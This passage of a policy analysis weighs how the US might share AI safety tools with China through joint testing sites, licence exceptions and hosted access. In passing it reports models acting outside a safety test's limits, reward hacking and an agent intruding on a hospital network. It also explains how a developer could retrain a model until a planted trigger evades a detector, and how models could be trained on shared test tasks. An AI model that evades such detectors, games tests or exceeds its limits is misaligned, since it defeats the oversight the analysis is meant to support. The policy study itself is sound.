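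Another proposal, from China, calls for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm, according to the Center for American Progress, which thinks a working group should find out what that means. A post from the state broadcaster CCTV said the United States should first show that its rules bind its own companies, with third-party audits. The think tank thinks much of this is already under way, partly because Illinois will require independent audits of the most advanced models from 2028.

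If the two governments agreed to test at a site in Singapore, each would contribute half of the secret tasks, and the developers would load their models onto computers with no outside connection. The staff would run the tests, report only which danger tests each model had passed, and wipe the machines. Neither government would see the other's tasks, but the staff would see them all, so intelligence services would try hard to recruit the staff. Beijing might also object to the location, because Singapore joined the United States and eight other countries in November in a pledge to protect sensitive AI technology and knowledge from "hostile actors" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

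Getting the models into the building may be harder than running the building. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece, says that the strongest independent testers rely on whatever access they can negotiate, and that nobody can yet say when a system has been tested enough to count as safe. An analyst interviewed for The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* says that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that China's latest national safety framework gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to follow a model's training.

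Staff at a joint site also can't tell whether the model a developer brings is the one it later sells. Chinese and Western researchers, including Jeffrey Ding, who studied the nuclear locks, address this kind of problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Examples would be inspectors' visits, cryptographic proofs about a computation and meters in a data centre. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. For now, a joint site could start with open-weight models, since anyone can confirm which version the site tested.

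### Withholding technical help

Trump doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, complains that the United States hasn't fully used China's dependence on foreign chips and cloud computing as leverage. On that view, giving China anything that makes it less dependent, even a safety tool, would weaken that leverage.

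Lohn argues that because Americans may give up energy, water, public money and some legal protections to help their AI companies, the benefits "should not accrue to China". Before Congress supports developers, he wants it to demand assurances that they can protect their technology. He also wants the US to admit more foreign researchers and try to keep them, since people take knowledge with them when they leave.

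Refusing to share anything is easy to administer, because nobody has to judge whether a recipient is honest. But China still gets a good deal through smuggled chips, distillation and recruitment, and Lohn himself puts Chinese models only about half a year behind the American leaders. He also thinks China is competing to spread cheap models widely, and notes that major American companies use them. If he is right, a fault in a Chinese model is partly an American problem. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* notes that testers have found Moonshot's Kimi K3 and several American models acting outside the intended limits of a safety test. Refusing to help contain the next version of Kimi would protect a short American lead but leave a known danger in place.

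The Korea Times argues for a milder version of this position, in which talks would only show each side what the other fears and how it is responding. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, told a panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

### The designs side by side

The table assumes an American supplier and a civilian Chinese recipient. For an Iranian recipient, the supplier would also need to qualify for an exemption or get permission from OFAC.

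| Design | What changes hands | Can the supplier withdraw it? | How it leaks | Dependence on the supplier | American permission | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Papers and code | No | Everyone has it from the start | Almost none | Usually none | The 1962 speech on nuclear locks |
| Findings and patches | Reports on single flaws, with repairs | No | Attackers study the patch, or the recipient passes on the report | Low, unless the recipient stops looking for flaws itself | Usually none for reports to whoever must fix the flaw | The 2017 exemption for vulnerability reports |
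| Hosted access | Use of a model or filter | Yes, within hours | Distillation and shared accounts | High | Disputed since June 2026 | Claude Mythos |
| Licence exception | Listed tools, tests and advice | Future transfers only | Copying, or use for another purpose | Moderate, mainly for updates | None for each transfer that meets the conditions | The Iran communications licence |
| Government exchange | Test procedures, perhaps results | No | Delegates brief their own developers | Low | Depends on whether the method is public | The 1994 agreement on warhead safety |
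| Joint testing | Results, while staff see models and tasks | Yes for access, no for what staff learn | Staff, or a break-in at the site | Moderate, on the site and its host country | Depends on the weights and tests brought in | The joint nuclear measurements of 1988 |
| No technical sharing | Nothing on purpose | Nothing to withdraw | Theft, distillation and recruitment continue | None from sharing | None | The refusal of locks to China |

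Rivals will probably find it easier to agree on papers and repairs than on hosted access, because nobody can take them back once they are shared. The supplier must therefore accept that the recipient will keep them permanently, even if relations collapse the following year.

### What a licence exception would need

The closest proposal to a licence exception for AI safety is a bill that Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley announced on 22 September 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. According to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*, the bill would remove legal barriers that stop American safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with their Chinese counterparts. Participants could not share proprietary intellectual property, information that would help with distillation, or sensitive information about cybersecurity or national security.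 The State and Commerce departments would report to Congress every month on negotiations with China. The bill would also authorise $100 million for the Commerce Department's testing centre, which is large relative to the centre's present budget.

This would protect conversations but do little to help people share tools. Almost every private test set is proprietary, and the ban, as IANS describes it, has no exception for owners that want to share. Experts might also find it hard to discuss hacking tests in detail without touching on sensitive cybersecurity information.

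Other export rules contain some useful terms. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since abandoned, made access to the best American models and large groups of chips conditional on safety and security measures. Licences to sell certain advanced chips to China now limit the computing power shipped there in a given product to half of what American customers receive, and the sales must not delay American orders, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A cap on volume is pointless for software that anyone can copy. Putting domestic customers first makes more sense, and a licence could require a developer to offer a repair to American users before sending it abroad.

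Using these precedents and the earlier cases, a workable exception for AI safety would need at least the following:

1. **A list of items.** It should name functions and versions, such as a filter against requests for pathogen design. A phrase like "safety tools" would cover nearly anything. It should also say what the exporter has to remove first, including dangerous answers, working exploits and elicitation techniques.
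2. **Barred users.** The exception should exclude military and intelligence bodies and companies on the Entity List, and cut off anyone caught misusing an item. Iran would need a matching general licence from OFAC.
3. **Limits on use.** Recipients would agree not to train models on the tests, pass them on, or use them against systems they don't own.
4. **Reporting.** The exporter would tell BIS within 30 days what it sent, to whom and why, and report any misuse within a few days. BIS would publish yearly totals, which would show whether companies actually use the exception.
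5. **Expiry and notice.** Each listing would lapse after a year unless the government reviewed the item again. Outside emergencies, recipients would get 90 days' notice before updates stopped.
6. **A deadline for answers.** BIS would have to settle doubtful cases within, say, 15 working days, so that nobody in a hurry could use the excuse of Loral's manager.

Reporting duties can deter honest recipients. According to a Fudan University commentary on American chip exceptions, Washington will probably ask for the chips to be monitored throughout their working life, possibly including their location. Reporting under a safety exception should cover only the tool that the exporter sent, not the rest of the recipient's network.

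### Testing the exception on a cyber evaluation suite

A cyber evaluation suite contains hacking tasks, a program that checks for success and, usually, reference solutions. It may also include attack tools that already need a licence for some users. The main danger is that the recipient trains a model on the tasks. Once the files are on a Chinese server, nobody outside can check whether the recipient keeps its promise not to do so.

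The supplier could catch some cheating afterwards by holding back tasks of equal difficulty. If a model solves 80 per cent of the shared tasks but only 50 per cent of the hidden ones, it was probably trained on the shared set. The supplier could then bar the recipient, but the model would keep the skill.

So the exception should not cover the full suite, but it could cover the scoring rules, the log format and old tasks that nearly every model already solves. For the harder tasks, the Chinese developer could give American testers hosted access to its model, and the testers would send back only the scores. The developer would still see each task, because its model has to read it, but it wouldn't get the checking program or the solutions. That is probably acceptable for a few dozen tasks but not for the full suite.

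The yearly review would matter a lot here, because tasks that are safe to share now may be good training material next year.

### Testing it on a detector for hidden behaviour

The other hard case is a tool that looks for triggers in a model, such as a phrase that makes the model write faulty code. The tool might try huge numbers of inputs or examine the model's internal activity for signs of a trigger. Both countries have reason to want one, since a Chinese company could check an American open-weight model before using it, and an American company could do the same with Qwen.

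A developer with its own copy of the detector can plant a trigger, test for it, change the training and repeat until the trigger goes undetected. The detector then gives everyone false confidence, including the Americans who built it. Armies could also use it to check their own systems for sabotage and then rely on them more.

Hosting doesn't work very well for the detector. To have a private model examined on an American server, a Chinese company would have to upload its weights, which would be unwise. The detector has to run on the company's own machines, so a licence exception is more useful for it than for the cyber suite.

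The listed detector could be an older version, while the supplier keeps private a newer one that works differently. If a model passed the old detector but failed the new one, the supplier would know that someone might have trained the model to evade the old one. For open-weight models, the supplier doesn't need to transfer a detector, because it can scan the models itself and publish what it finds.

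It should publish carefully, though. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a planted trigger, and the detector finds 90 per cent of triggers but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of clean models. It would raise about eleven false alarms for every trigger it finds. Two governments that already suspect each other could easily mistake a false alarm for evidence of sabotage. The exception should therefore require the supplier to send the underlying evidence with any alarm, so the accused developer can check it.

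Under those conditions, the detector passes the test better than the cyber suite because a rival gains less from copying it and both sides have a use for it.

### Who should decide

The government acted alone in June when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models. Six days later, four members of Congress from both parties asked for the legal basis, the technical evaluations and the review process, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). They particularly wanted the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision. The Center for American Progress calls the review system that has developed since then a secret form of licensing. It also points out that the system exempts Chinese open-weight models, so American developers face more restrictions in the United States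 than Chinese developers do.

Developers understand the tool best, but leaving the choice to them has two problems. They know little about who really controls a research institute in Beijing, and their commercial interests can bias their judgment. A developer that hopes to sell filters in China will tend to describe them as a public good with no military value, while one that competes with the recipient will tend to find the same filters too dangerous to share.

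Like the exporter, a government that earns money from an export has a reason to call it safe. In December 2025 Trump announced that American companies could sell advanced chips to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from FDD, a think tank that opposes such sales, calls this "pay-to-play".

It would make sense to divide the decision among three parties. The developer would choose whether to offer a tool, since it owns it. The government could veto the recipient, since it has the intelligence on recipients. Someone paid by neither, such as the licensed private verifiers that the Washington Examiner piece favours, would measure how much capability the tool gives away. If the government refused, it would have to give its reasons to the developer, or to Congress in private if they were secret.

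That arrangement works when a developer wants to share too much, but not when it wants to share too little. If a company solved reward hacking and its coding agents sold better as a result, its shareholders would want it to keep the method secret. The government could buy the right to publish the method, which is roughly how it came to have nuclear locks it could discuss in 1962. Lohn wants developers to prove they can protect their technology before they receive public support, and Congress could also make publishing control methods a condition of that support. Pushing this too far would backfire, because companies could relabel their safety research as product development or do less of it.

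A developer could also share only part of what it knows, for example by publishing the test that reveals reward hacking but not the fix. Chinese developers could then at least see whether they have the problem. The company would lose some of its lead, since a rival that can measure a fault will repair it sooner, but it would lose much less than if it shared the fix.

Emergencies need a simpler rule. If a developer discovers at night that its agent is inside a Chinese hospital's network, the developer shouldn't have to wait for a verifier, a licence or a sales director. The law could let the developer immediately send the hospital whatever it needs to block the agent, and tell BIS the next morning.
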